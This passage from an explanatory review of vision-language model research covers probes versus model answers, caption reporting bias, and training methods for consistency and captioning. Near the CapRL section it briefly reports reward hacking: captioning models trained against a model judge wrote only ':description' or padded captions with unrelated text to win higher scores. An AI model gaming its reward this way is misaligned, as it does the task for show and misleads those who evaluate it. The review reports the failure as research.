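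The argument fails when the question comes before the image, because the image tokens can then attend to the question. It also fails for InstructBLIP, one of the models in the POPE tests. Its connector receives the instruction together with the image features, so the language model gets different image tokens for different questions. A third exception is any model that lets image tokens attend to the text after them. In such models, a format gap can arise in the image tokens themselves.

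### Decoding a fact, reporting it and using it

To find out whether hidden states contain a fact, researchers train a probe. For the red cup, this would take four steps:

1. Run the model on several hundred photographs, half of them with a red cup, and record the hidden state h at a chosen position and layer.
2. Fit a simple classifier to the labels, usually p(cup) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))). Only w and b change, and the model itself stays as it is.
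3. Choose the layer and other settings on a second set of photographs and measure accuracy on a third.
4. Repeat the procedure with shuffled labels and with a grey image. A probe that still does well has learned something other than the cup.

A successful probe shows that the fact can be decoded. Showing that the model can report it requires a prompt that produces correct answers both when the cup is there and when it isn't, and showing that the model uses the information requires establishing that a particular reply depends on it.

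Decoding information from a hidden state is not enough to show that the model uses it. A probe meant to detect a cup may respond to the saucer that usually stands next to it. The probe may also combine parts of the vector in a way that no later layer does, or read a part that later layers ignore. Changing the hidden states and observing the reply gives better evidence. Researchers can delete the direction w that the probe reads, strengthen it, or replace a hidden state with the one from another image, which they call patching. They can also block the attention of later tokens to the image. Each test needs a control with a random change of the same size, since any large enough disturbance will alter some replies.

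*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) found that a probe could read the correct answer from a model's hidden state more often than the model gave it. The model gets two images containing the same four squiggles (random closed curves) in different places. One squiggle in the first image is labeled "Ref", and the model has to say which of the squiggles A to D in the second image matches it. Qwen3-VL-8B got 41% right, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe on the hidden state at the position where the model picks its letter got 64%. After correcting the model's output for its preference for certain letters, the gap was still 21 points.

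The probe could often decode the right answer at the position where the model chose its letter. Zhang then removed the part of the hidden state that the probe reads, or made it two or four times as strong, but accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, no more than with random edits.

This null result is not decisive, because the layer has only a little influence on the answer and the model could still use the signal at another layer. To test whether the layer affects the answer, Zhang pushed the hidden state strongly towards a letter the model had not chosen. The answer switched to that letter for only 2.8 to 3.8% of the squiggle questions, compared with at most 0.4% for random pushes.

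The same edits had no effect when the model matched points between two pictures of the same scene, a task it got right 77% of the time. A probe can therefore match the model's correct answers without detecting the signal that produced them.

### A model against its own vision encoder

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Hidden in Plain Sight: VLMs Overlook Their Visual Representations* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025). (Yan and colleagues' *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which hid problems in a task, is unrelated.) Fu and colleagues combined each of four image encoders with the same language model, Vicuna v1.5. They kept the encoders frozen, so each full model had exactly the same visual features as its encoder alone.

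They compared the two on six tasks. For three of these, the first image has a marked point and the second has four candidates. To read the answer from the encoder, they picked the candidate whose feature vector was most similar to that of the marked point. The full model got the same images as a multiple-choice question. The readouts needed no training except for depth, where they trained a small network on another dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four encoders:

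| Task | Encoder readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two pictures of a scene | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Which of two objects is closer | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Which picture has the same art style | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| Which image shows a different object | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| Same part on two different objects of a kind | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Parts with the same use | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 |

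(The paper's text calls the drop for depth the smallest, but the last two rows have smaller ones.)

The full models did little or no better with the real image than with a blank one. On parts with the same use, they scored 16% on four-option questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that they preferred particular letters, and their answers were distributed similarly with and without the image. Some of the gap is therefore due to response bias.

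Fu and colleagues looked for the loss in three places:

- They applied the readouts to the connector and to each layer of the language model. Most of the information was still there, although for two tasks one model's readout fell sharply in the last layer.
- They trained up to ten extra prompt vectors on 1,000 examples of each task, in case the wording was at fault. This helped only slightly.
- They fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. Training the language model helped most on nearly all tasks.

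They conclude that the language model fails to use visual information that is easily accessible. However, the readouts had an advantage because they were given the points to compare and the right criterion, similarity, while the model had to find small letters in the image and interpret the question. Fine-tuning teaches a model the task as well as better use of its features, so the last test can't fully separate these two effects.

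*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) qualifies the finding that the information survives. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the information needed to match points improved in layers 7 to 10 and then declined steadily. The encoder had also lost some of it during multimodal training, since the original encoder did better on all six of the study's probing tasks. The model can draw on the image tokens at every layer when it describes an image or answers a question, so a decline in the later layers doesn't necessarily make the information unavailable.

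### Two places to lose a comparison

Zhang tried to make the comparison fairer by restricting the probe to the position from which the model answers. The gap then disappeared on photographs. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to find the same part on two different objects, such as the same leg on two animals, it was right 43.8% of the time and the probe 43.3%. A readout from the image tokens did 16 points better than the probe, so the information was in the image tokens but had not reached the answering position. With the squiggles, the information had reached that position, but the model's output didn't reflect it.

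Zhang also traced how information passes between the two images. The second image's tokens can attend to the first image's, but not the reverse, so the model can compare the images only through attention from the second image's tokens or through later tokens. Zhang identified 32 attention heads that seemed to carry this comparison. An attention head is a component that lets a token take in information from earlier ones. Zhang then made these heads spread their attention evenly over the first image, which kept the total amount of attention the same but stopped the heads from focusing on particular parts of the image.

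| Qwen3-VL-8B | Normal accuracy | Attention spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 41.2% | 24.0% |
| Same point in two pictures of a scene | 76.2% | 44.0% |
| Same part on two different objects | 46.6% | 44.4% |

Interfering with the control sets of heads lowered accuracy by no more than 3.6 points on any task. Interfering with the heads under study changed the model's answers, so this result, unlike the probe's 64%, is evidence that the model uses them. The effect was small on the last task, apparently because the model hardly used these heads to compare the parts.

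Zhang also fine-tuned a copy of the model on that last task, allowing changes in every layer, and its accuracy rose by 35 points. Inserting only the attention pattern of the 32 heads from this copy into the original model recovered 35% to 51% of the gain across three training runs, while random sets of heads recovered at most 7%. The pathway was therefore already in the original model, and training made it more selective.

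*Seeing but Not Believing* reports that deeper layers in several model families attend to the relevant region of an image even when the answer is wrong. High attention shows where a token could get information from, but not how the model uses that information.

### Details that have no name

Most of these tasks involve points and shapes that are hard to put into words. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that this difficulty causes the gap. They think models turn what is in the image into words and then compare the words. A bicycle pedal has a name that works in both pictures, but the joint between two tubes of the frame has no common name.

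They split about 23,000 questions on matching parts by whether the marked part had a well-known name. They also made a simpler test with familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, and with squiggles. The model answered either at once or after reasoning in writing. The readout compared hidden states at the marked places, as Fu and colleagues had done. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the accuracies in percent were:

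| What the model has to match | Immediate answer | After written reasoning | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part with a name | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Part without a name | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shape | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggle | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |

Written reasoning raised accuracy on named parts nearly to that of the readout. On squiggles it lowered accuracy by 19 points, because the model described them in vague or false terms and then relied on those descriptions. Describing before deciding helped with the frisbee and the dress because "white" and "red" are short, accurate words for what mattered, but when no such words exist, a description can lose details that the comparison needs.

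If models do poorly because they lack names for what they see, teaching them names should help. Shahgir and colleagues taught two small models a name for each of ten squiggles, using single images so that the models got no practice at comparing images. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on the matching task rose from 29% to 86% with everyday names such as "brick" and to 63% with random strings such as "0QK2Z2". Gemma 3 4B did best with random strings, which raised its accuracy from 31% to 65%.

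But names weren't necessary. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-2B directly on 1,000 pairs of images with squiggles, it matched 98.7% of new squiggles of the same complexity. It also matched over 90% of simple and medium mazes, which were not in its training. The model can't have learned names for shapes it had never seen, so it must have become better at comparing them visually.

This training, which used multiple-choice questions about squiggles, also improved free-text descriptions of quite different images. The researchers showed Qwen3-VL-2B pairs of computer-generated scenes and asked it to describe the differences. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, graded the replies from 0 to 10 against a list of correct descriptions. After training, the average grade rose from 4.5 to 5.1, and the share of replies graded 8 or higher rose from 24.7% to 33.1%.

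The gain is modest and comes from one small model. The prompt also stated that there were differences and listed shape, colour, position and size to inspect, so the model had fewer choices to make about what to mention than in an ordinary description. Training a second copy on an unrelated image task would have shown whether the gain came from the comparisons or from further training of any kind.

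Zhang disputes that missing names explain the gap. In *Seen but Unsaid*, familiar shapes raised both the model's accuracy and the probe's, but the gap between them hardly changed. For the 8B model, the gap for squiggles differed from the gap for familiar shapes by only 1.8 points. Zhang also tested separately how accurately the model could name the marked shape and find the letter for a named shape. Based on those results, it should have matched about 82% of the familiar shapes, but it matched 63%. As with the colour comparisons, the model could do each part and still fail to combine them.

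The two studies differ in their results as well as their explanations. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 99.7% of familiar shapes in one and about two thirds in the other. Shahgir and colleagues started the model's reply with "The correct answer is (", while Zhang used a different answer format and different images. Accuracy of 99.7% leaves almost no room for a gap on familiar shapes, so a naming effect is bound to look large. Names clearly help models compare things, but how much of the gap they explain seems to depend on test details unrelated to names.

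### When a probe finds nothing

A probe can also miss information that the model has. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, tested Qwen3-VL-4B on 570 attributes of objects in photographs, such as whether a person is laughing. The model answered yes/no questions about them correctly 83.0% of the time. A trained probe reached 69.6%. The five attributes with the largest gaps were:

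| Attribute | Model's answer | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 93.2% | 59.5% |
| Black-haired | 93.9% | 61.0% |
| Laughing | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| Pale blue | 93.5% | 65.2% |
| Bright blue | 94.3% | 67.0% |

If the model had given no answers, someone might have concluded from the probes that it could barely tell whether a person was laughing.

The paper calls these attributes "nonlinearly decodable", but simpler explanations for the probes' failure remain. Each probe was trained on only 16 positive and 16 negative examples. Its input was the average of all the image tokens that cover the object, and a smile takes up only a few of the tokens that cover a person. A probe with more examples, or one that could pick out single tokens, might have succeeded. The attributes are also the most extreme of 570, so chance will have widened their gaps somewhat.

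The method that gives the paper its name avoids training on labels. For a fixed question, the researchers calculate how the language model's final hidden state would change if the image tokens changed slightly. Averaged over a few images, this gives a matrix J, and the score of a possible answer t is

score(t) = w_t · J(v − v₀)

Here v is the average of the object's image tokens, v₀ is the same average over the example images, and w_t is the row for t in W, the matrix the model uses to score its next token. The result is a linear approximation of how the model gets from the image to an answer.

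The same directions can also alter the answer. The researchers add one of them to the object's image tokens, ask a question and count how often the model gives the intended new answer. They compared several methods with edits of equal length:

| Names of common objects | Reads the right name | Changes the answer as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 86.8% | 9.7% |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 78.7% | 43.8% |

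The trained probe was better at identifying objects, slightly surpassing the model's own answers (82.3%). But pushing the image tokens along the probe's directions rarely changed the answer as intended. With 256 examples per name instead of 16, this worked even less often, in 5.0% of cases. So the features that best predict a fact are not necessarily the ones the model's answer depends on. The edits were about as long as the average image vector, so they show what can change an answer but not which features normally produce it.

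### Recognising a thing and knowing a fact about it

Some questions need more than the image. If a model gives the wrong country for a photographed palace, it may have mistaken the building for another, or it may have recognised it and not known where it stands. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separate these cases with a series of questions to the same model:

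1. Does it recognise the thing? The model has to say "yes" to the right name and "no" to three wrong ones of the same type. A model that always says "yes" fails, and one that flips a coin passes only one time in sixteen.
2. Does it answer the factual question correctly?
3. If not, does it succeed when the question names the thing, as in "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?"

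They tested four open models on about 7,000 questions, after removing any that a model had answered correctly with a blank image. The ranges cover the four models:

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the thing | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognised it, gave the fact only when the question named it | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Recognised it, did not give the fact even then | 51–64% | 37–38% |

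In most failures, the model had already passed the recognition check. One model, for example, confirmed that an insect was a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, but placed it on the East Coast of North America. Counting such an answer as a visual error would understate what the model can recognise.

The middle row is closest to a format gap. The model can identify the actor and has stored the actor's year of birth, but doesn't connect the two when the actor appears only in the image. Earlier studies cited by Vo and colleagues suggest that the model identifies the person too late, after the layers that would look up the fact. Asking it to write the name first helps, because the name is then available as text from the first layer on.

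The recognition check may be too easy, though. The wrong names were random members of the same broad group, so a model that recognised an animal only as some kind of fox might still reject "whale" and accept the right species. Some of the errors in the lower two rows may therefore be failures to recognise the exact species. Vo and colleagues describe the categories as "operational diagnostics", not established causes.

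Their probe results fit the argument from token order. Hidden states from the end of the prompt were much better than the last image token's at predicting whether a model would answer correctly about something it had recognised (62.7 against 36.0, with 29.6 for random guessing). If the image comes first, the image token's state is the same whether the question is about the actor's birthplace or year of birth, so it can hardly predict which of the two the model will get right. The image token was better at predicting recognition (86.7 against 79.4, with 74.5 for guessing).

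*Modal Aphasia* (2025) found a different gap in models that produce both images and text. They can draw a film poster accurately from memory but misdescribe it. The drawing shows that the model stored the poster's appearance during training, and the faulty description shows that it can't reliably put what it stored into words. Because the poster isn't in the model's context, this is a failure of recall rather than a failure to read image tokens.

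### The same edit under a question and a caption request

Locating the format gap itself would require running the same intervention twice, once with a question and once with a request for a description. None of the studies above does this systematically. Nearly all their measurements come from multiple-choice, yes/no or one-word answers.

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* changes the image tokens before the model reads any request, so its edits can affect every kind of reply. When the researchers removed the direction for "blurry" from the image tokens of a taxi, the model said the car had stopped. In another test, they altered the pixels of a photograph of a poisonous fly agaric so that its image tokens resembled those of an edible mushroom. When asked to "Describe this mushroom in two sentences", Ministral 3 14B described young morels. Similar changes to a photograph of a dress altered both a yes/no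 answer about the dress's condition and a free-form opinion on whether it was a good buy.

These examples show that answers and descriptions can depend on the same information in the image tokens, but they are hand-picked, and the paper gives no success rate for descriptions. De Senneville and colleagues also note that when they changed four attributes of an object at once and asked an indirect question, the model didn't always mention all four. This looks like ordinary omission, but they didn't count how often it happened or ask directly about each attribute the model left out.

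Zhang cites a 2026 study by Gandikota and Bau, who found attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that follow the region the model is describing. Redirecting these heads changes what the model describes. A natural next step is to test whether the model needs the same heads to answer a question about that region.

A paired experiment could use two versions of the kitchen photograph, one with the red cup and one without. The researcher runs the model on the version without the cup and replaces the image tokens' hidden states with those from the version with the cup. Because the prompt comes after the image, the replacement is identical whether the prompt asks a question or requests a description. For the question, the researcher measures the change in the margin between "yes" and "no". For the description, the researcher measures the share of, say, 100 sampled captions that mention a cup.

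If the answer changed to "yes" and none of the captions mentioned the cup, the information would be reaching the answer but not the captions. If 10 of the captions mentioned it, the information would be reaching both, but the model would usually be writing about something else. One caption per image wouldn't be enough to distinguish these two cases.

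## Training data and training methods that change the gap

A vision-language model may detect a cup in an image but not mention it, because it learned from captions in which people leave out what seems obvious or irrelevant to them. Researchers call this tendency reporting bias. For example, someone who posts a photograph of a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many people are behind the field.

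### What captions leave out

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) uses theories of conversation to predict what captions will lack. Speakers usually give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A caption is likely to say "a group of cats" because counting all six takes effort and the number isn't normally needed. It is unlikely to say "there are no parrots", which would puzzle a reader who had no reason to expect any. It will usually leave out that a cat is to the left of a dog, because mentioning the side suggests that it matters. It will also usually leave out that a thrown ball will fall, because readers already know that.

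They then looked for counts, spatial relations, negation and time in four sets of training text. LAION-2B consists of images and their accompanying text from web pages. The others were COCO's captions and the training data of two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. A program searched for words such as "two", "left of", "not" and "before", and the researchers checked samples of 100 matches by hand to estimate how many really described the image in this way. The table shows the estimated share of texts, in percent:

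| Training text | Counts | Space | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO captions | 10.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo | 16.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. The estimates are somewhat too low, because the search covered only four spatial phrases and missed words such as "behind" and "without". Captions written by AI models have similar gaps, judging by LLaVA-1.5's training text, much of which GPT-4 wrote. These captions also add errors. Number words appeared in 12.4% of the LLaVA-1.5 texts, but only about half of the matches passed the check, and many of the rest gave wrong counts.

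### More data or different instructions

Kamath and colleagues tested whether more data helps by comparing 32 versions of OpenCLIP, which matches images with captions but doesn't write any. The versions differed in size and were trained on 80 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. More computation improved counting, but far too slowly to reach human accuracy at any realistic scale. It barely helped with negation and didn't help with space or time. The largest model chose the right caption for only 13% of the negation questions, when guessing would get 25%, because these models tend to ignore the word "not".

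This evidence concerns adding more of the same kind of data to one kind of model. Among models that write text, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 62% on spatial questions and the 7-billion version scored 38%. Qwen2-VL-7B, whose training data isn't public, scored 98%. All the models in the study had difficulty with negation, though all date from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's o1 did best on negation, at 65%.

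Changing the instructions to annotators had a large effect. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 COCO images under four sets of instructions, three from existing datasets and one that explicitly asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind:

| Instructions | Counts | Space | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 23 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
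| LLaVA-1.5 | 38 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Molmo | 43 | 21 | 12 | 1 |
| All four requested | 39 | 14 | 52 | 44 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo instructions mention counts and positions, and those are mostly what the instructions elicited. Requiring longer captions did not make up for the lack of a specific request. When people had to write at least 50 words under COCO's instructions, half of their captions contained counts and a fifth contained spatial relations, but none contained negation or time.

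Reporting bias could affect a model in two ways. When few captions give a number, the model has few examples to learn counting from, and it also learns that a caption doesn't need a number. Only the second effect would create a format gap, because the first would hurt answers as well as descriptions. The benchmarks in this study use closed-form questions, so they test the first effect.

Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. The added examples were questions about numbers of objects, not captions, and the researchers measured answers. A model trained this way might count better when asked and still write "several laptops" in a description.

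### Checking a model's answers against its own judgment

Training can also target the disagreement between formats directly. One approach is to train for generator-validator consistency, an idea from work on text that ConBench applied to images. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) reported in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* that ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8 (the generator's reply), but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 (the validator's reply).

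A model that approves every answer would pass the simplest version of this test, so for some tasks the model must write both a right and a wrong answer. For 89,541 − 9,374, it might give 80,167 as the correct answer and 98,815 as the incorrect one. In a separate prompt, the model then sees one of the two and judges whether the computation is correct. It is consistent if it answers "True" to 80,167 or "False" to 98,815, so always answering "True" scores 50%.

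GPT-4's judgments of answers agreed with the answers it generated in 76% of cases across five tasks. To improve this consistency in an older open model, Alpaca-30B, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues had it generate and judge answers, then fine-tuned it only on the pairs that agreed. After three rounds, its consistency rose from 65% to 94%. Fine-tuning on all the pairs gave no improvement, so the gain came from selecting pairs that agreed rather than from the extra training.

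Consistency rose much more than accuracy. On arithmetic, the retrained model was consistent 96.5% of the time, but only 73% of its answers and 83% of its judgments were correct. A vision-language model could likewise learn to repeat the same mistake in both formats.

### From agreement to ranking

A yes/no check covers only the answers that a model produces. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding et al., 2025) compares scores for a whole range of possible answers. For the question "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?", the validator's score is the usual yes/no margin, log p(Yes) − log p(No).

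The generator's score is log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that the model continues "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". The measure of consistency is the correlation between the two scores across many questions and answers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, answered that poodles are mammals but was unlikely to complete the sentence with "mammal". It also made the opposite error, answering "No" when asked whether olives are fruit even though "fruit" was its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of".

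RankAlign trains the validator to rank answers in the same order as the generator. For two answers, where the generator clearly prefers answer w to answer l, the loss that training reduces is

loss = −log σ(β × [log p(Yes | w) − log p(Yes | l)])

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Suppose the model is more likely to call a poodle a dog than a mammal, but gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 for "dog" and 0.90 for "mammal". With β = 1, the loss is 0.92, and swapping the two probabilities would lower it to 0.51.

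Averaged over models and tasks, the correlation rose by 0.32. But both answers in the example are true, and training lowers the model's confidence in one of them. On a set of trivia questions, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, while the share of correct answers that it confirmed fell from 64% to 40%. The share of questions for which the first word of the correct answer was among its 100 most likely words fell from 89% to 45%. Two Llama models lost little of their ability to generate answers.

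### Allowing for rare answers

A low probability can mean that an answer is rare, not that the model considers it wrong. Asked for a noble gas, people say "helium" far more often than "oganesson", though both are correct. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this by also asking the model for a wrong answer. For an idealised agent that never says what it believes to be false, they derive

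p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) × r

Here p_V is the probability that the agent judges the answer correct, p_G is the probability of giving it when asked for a correct answer, and p_G′ is the probability of giving it when asked for an incorrect one. The factor r compares how readily the agent gives the answer in the two situations. They can't measure r and set it to 1, which leaves the corrected score

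s = log p_G − log p_G′

Made-up numbers show what the correction does:

| Answer | p_G, asked for a noble gas | p_G′, asked for a wrong answer | p_G / p_G′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Oganesson | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 20 |
| Oxygen | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

Without the correction, oxygen scores above oganesson. With it, the two noble gases tie and oxygen comes last.

The training method, FLORA, works in the opposite direction to RankAlign, changing the generator to match the validator. If the validator prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, the main part of the loss is

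loss = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻))

Another part trains the model on labeled examples. A version of the score that takes less compute replaces p_G′ with the probability of the answer without a prompt.

When the task was to name members of a category, the correction alone raised the correlation between Gemma-2-9B's two scores from 0.32 to 0.48, so part of the apparent inconsistency came from how it was measured. Training with FLORA raised the correlation to 0.74, about the same as with RankAlign (0.75). On Python exercises, the correlation for Gemma 4 31B reached 0.76 with FLORA, compared with 0.49 for the best of the earlier methods. A correct program scored higher than an incorrect one 94% of the time, up from 73%. FLORA didn't make the validators less accurate.

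Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues measured how models rank fixed sets of answers, but didn't show that the answers models write improve. All the results on generator-validator training above also come from tasks without images. A true statement about an image can be unlikely in a description because it isn't worth mentioning, which FLORA's correction doesn't address. A model that confirms that the cup is there when asked but omits it from a short caption isn't contradicting itself, so it would be a mistake to train models to make every confirmed fact likely in a description.

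### Fewer hallucinations without shorter descriptions

Training against hallucination can widen the gap, because the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make fewer claims. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, which has a model produce several replies and makes those with higher rewards more likely. The usual methods give the whole description one reward, so a false mention of a vase also discourages the model from mentioning a cup that is in the image.

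Long and colleagues instead reward each clause separately. They took 5,000 COCO images and had a language model with vision, Qwen3.6-27B, mark each of 160 kinds of object as present or absent, with people checking samples. The reward for a clause is

- −1 if it names any absent object,
- +1 if it names a real object that the description hasn't mentioned yet,
- 0 if it only repeats real objects,
- −0.1 if it names none of the 160 kinds.

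If an image shows a red cup on a table but no vase, the clauses in "A red cup stands on the table, a vase sits beside it, and the mood is calm" would score +1, −1 and −0.1. The small penalty for the mood clause discourages filler.

The table gives results before and after training, in percent. Hallucination is the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the image.

| Test | Hallucination | Coverage | Closed-form accuracy |
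|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's 80 classes | 15.1 → 13.4 | 64.3 → 73.7 | – |
| The 160 kinds of object | 11.8 → 9.4 | 50.5 → 69.6 | – |
| AMBER | 4.9 → 4.8 | 64.0 → 73.2 | 83.9 → 87.4 |

Training mainly improved coverage. For every 100 objects in COCO's labels, the descriptions named 64 real objects before training and 74 after, while the number of absent objects they named stayed at about 11. The hallucination rate fell because the model made more true claims.

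GRPO, a standard method, did worse than clause-level training on the same images and labels when it gave one reward per description. On COCO, it lowered the score that combines coverage with the share of mentions that are real from 73.2 to 66.5, while clause-level rewards raised the score to 79.6. In a separate test with detailed descriptions, GRPO reduced the number of facts per description from about 42 to 32, while clause-level training left it roughly unchanged.

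The retrained model's closed-form accuracy improves mostly because it describes the image first, then answers with both the image and the description available. When the original model did the same, its accuracy rose from 83.9% to 86.9%, so training added only half a point. Precision and recall both rose, which suggests that describing the image first made the answers more accurate rather than just shifting them towards "yes" or "no".

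The labels strongly affected what the model learned to mention. Long and colleagues also trained a version with rewards based only on COCO's 80 classes. Its coverage of those classes rose by 14.5 points, but its coverage of the wider set of 160 kinds rose by only 1.5. Testing on COCO's classes alone would have made the improvement look much broader than it was.

### Rewarding captions that answer questions

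A list of objects says nothing about the figures in a chart or the text on a sign. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, turned caption-only answering into a reward that can cover any kind of fact. Their method has four steps:

1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes multiple-choice questions about each image.
2. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B tries each question with and without the image. A question stays in the set only if the model gets it right with the image and wrong without it.
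3. The model in training, which also starts out as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, writes several captions without seeing the questions.
4. A text-only reader model answers the questions from each caption, with the options in random order.

The reward is the reader's accuracy over N sampled questions:

R = (number of correct answers) / N

To test the result, Xing and colleagues had a reader answer questions from 11 benchmarks using only the captions. Average accuracy rose from 39.9% to 48.3%, the same as with captions from the untrained 72-billion-parameter model. Most of the gain came from text-heavy images. Accuracy on infographics rose from 40.2% to 64.8%, but accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level problems, rose only from 35.1% to 38.1%.

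In a smaller experiment with 20,000 images, one question per image produced most of the gain, raising the average on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 48.0%. Three questions per image raised it to 48.5%. Since the model couldn't predict which fact a question would cover, it had to describe more of the image.

Xing and colleagues also tried using another model to grade the captions directly. One judge gave short captions higher scores, and the captioning model eventually wrote only ":description". Another judge gave long captions higher scores, and the captioning model added passages unrelated to the image. *CapRL++* (2026), which extends the method to video, reports the same two failures.

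A reward based on questions is harder to exploit, but it still doesn't penalize false claims that no question covers. It also doesn't depend on whether a person would find the caption readable. The main test closely resembles the training, since a fine-tuned version of the same reader model answers the questions.

Using the captions to train other models provides better evidence. Xing and colleagues replaced the captions in two existing datasets with CapRL's and kept the images. Models trained on the recaptioned datasets scored 2.0 and 2.8 points higher on average across 12 benchmarks. Those models answered from images, so the captions must have contained information useful beyond the original test.

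### Rewards from a checklist

Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, reward captions with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for each image. If a caption meets criterion k, b_k is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is

R = Σ w_k b_k / Σ w_k

For the kitchen, a rubric might give a weight of 3 to mentioning the red cup, 2 to placing it at the edge of the table and 1 to describing the light. A caption that mentions the cup and describes the light but not the cup's position would score 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

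Qwen3-VL-8B writes captions, composes rubrics and judges captions against them. It first learns all three tasks from 20,000 examples written by GPT-5.5. In the second stage, it composes each rubric from the image, reference captions and four of its own current captions, so that the criteria can target differences between the captions. The rewards are used to train only the copy of the model that writes captions. After each step, the parameters of the copy that composes rubrics and judges move 1% of the way towards the caption writer's new parameters, which keeps the two copies similar.

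This reward does not use questions, so answering questions from captions alone is a more independent test here than it is for CapRL. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 63.2% to 67.2%, with 1.7 points of the gain coming from the GPT-5.5 examples. The CaptionQA score rose from 80.4 to 84.2. A language model judged the new captions better than the original model's in 73% of comparisons, compared with 53% after the first stage alone.

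The judge sees only the caption and the rubric, so the rubric has to include criteria that would expose the caption's errors. Ji and colleagues give the example of a caption that describes a page with four columns of car listings as having two. That caption would still meet a criterion that only requires it to mention a grid of cars.

They also compared captions from CapRL models with captions from the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. The judge preferred the captions from a 4-billion-parameter CapRL model in 43% of cases. This could mean that captions written to answer questions are less appealing to read, but the CapRL model was also half the size of Qwen3-VL-8B. Separating the effect of training from that of size would require comparing the CapRL model with its own untrained version.

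### New use or new perception?

Xing and colleagues say that training let the model make full use of its "inherent knowledge". Step 2 of their method supports this, because it kept only questions that the starting model had answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. Some of the correct answers were guesses. If a model guesses independently each time among four options, a question it can't answer still has a 19% chance of passing this filter (0.25 × 0.75). But most of the training probably rewarded the model for writing down facts it could already report when asked.

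A large effect from a short training run supports the same conclusion but doesn't prove it. Qwen3-VL-2B mostly failed to match squiggles before training, but after training on 1,000 pairs of images, it matched new ones almost perfectly. Fine-tuning on radiologists' reports may improve a model's recognition of findings as well as its reporting of them.

Long and colleagues froze the image encoder during their 312 training steps, so it could not learn new visual features. The language model could still learn to interpret the existing features better, and Fu and colleagues found that training the language model helped most on nearly all their tasks. Freezing the encoder therefore narrows down what changed, but it doesn't show whether the change was in recognizing what is in an image or in reporting it.

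Asking the same closed-form questions before and after training gives more direct evidence. If coverage rises while accuracy on questions about the same objects stays the same, the model has mainly changed what it mentions. Long and colleagues made a similar comparison on general benchmarks, where scores hardly changed. The model scored 53.8% on MMMU both times, for example. But the benchmark questions aren't about the 160 kinds of object whose coverage rose.

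Two further controls test other explanations for the improvement. One is to ask the original model for a longer or more complete description, since a better prompt may achieve the same coverage without training. The other is to train a second copy for the same number of steps, but with rewards from mismatched images. If that copy's descriptions improve as much, the cause is a change in length or style, not the information in the rewards.

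The clearest test would sort facts in new images by whether the original model could confirm them when asked. Suppose it reliably confirms 800 of 1,000 cups, repeatedly fails to confirm the other 200, and correctly answers no when asked about absent cups. If the trained model's descriptions mention more of the 800, training has helped it use an ability it already had. If they also mention many of the 200, without naming more cups that aren't there, training has taught it to recognise cups it previously missed.

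## How to build a paired test and read its result

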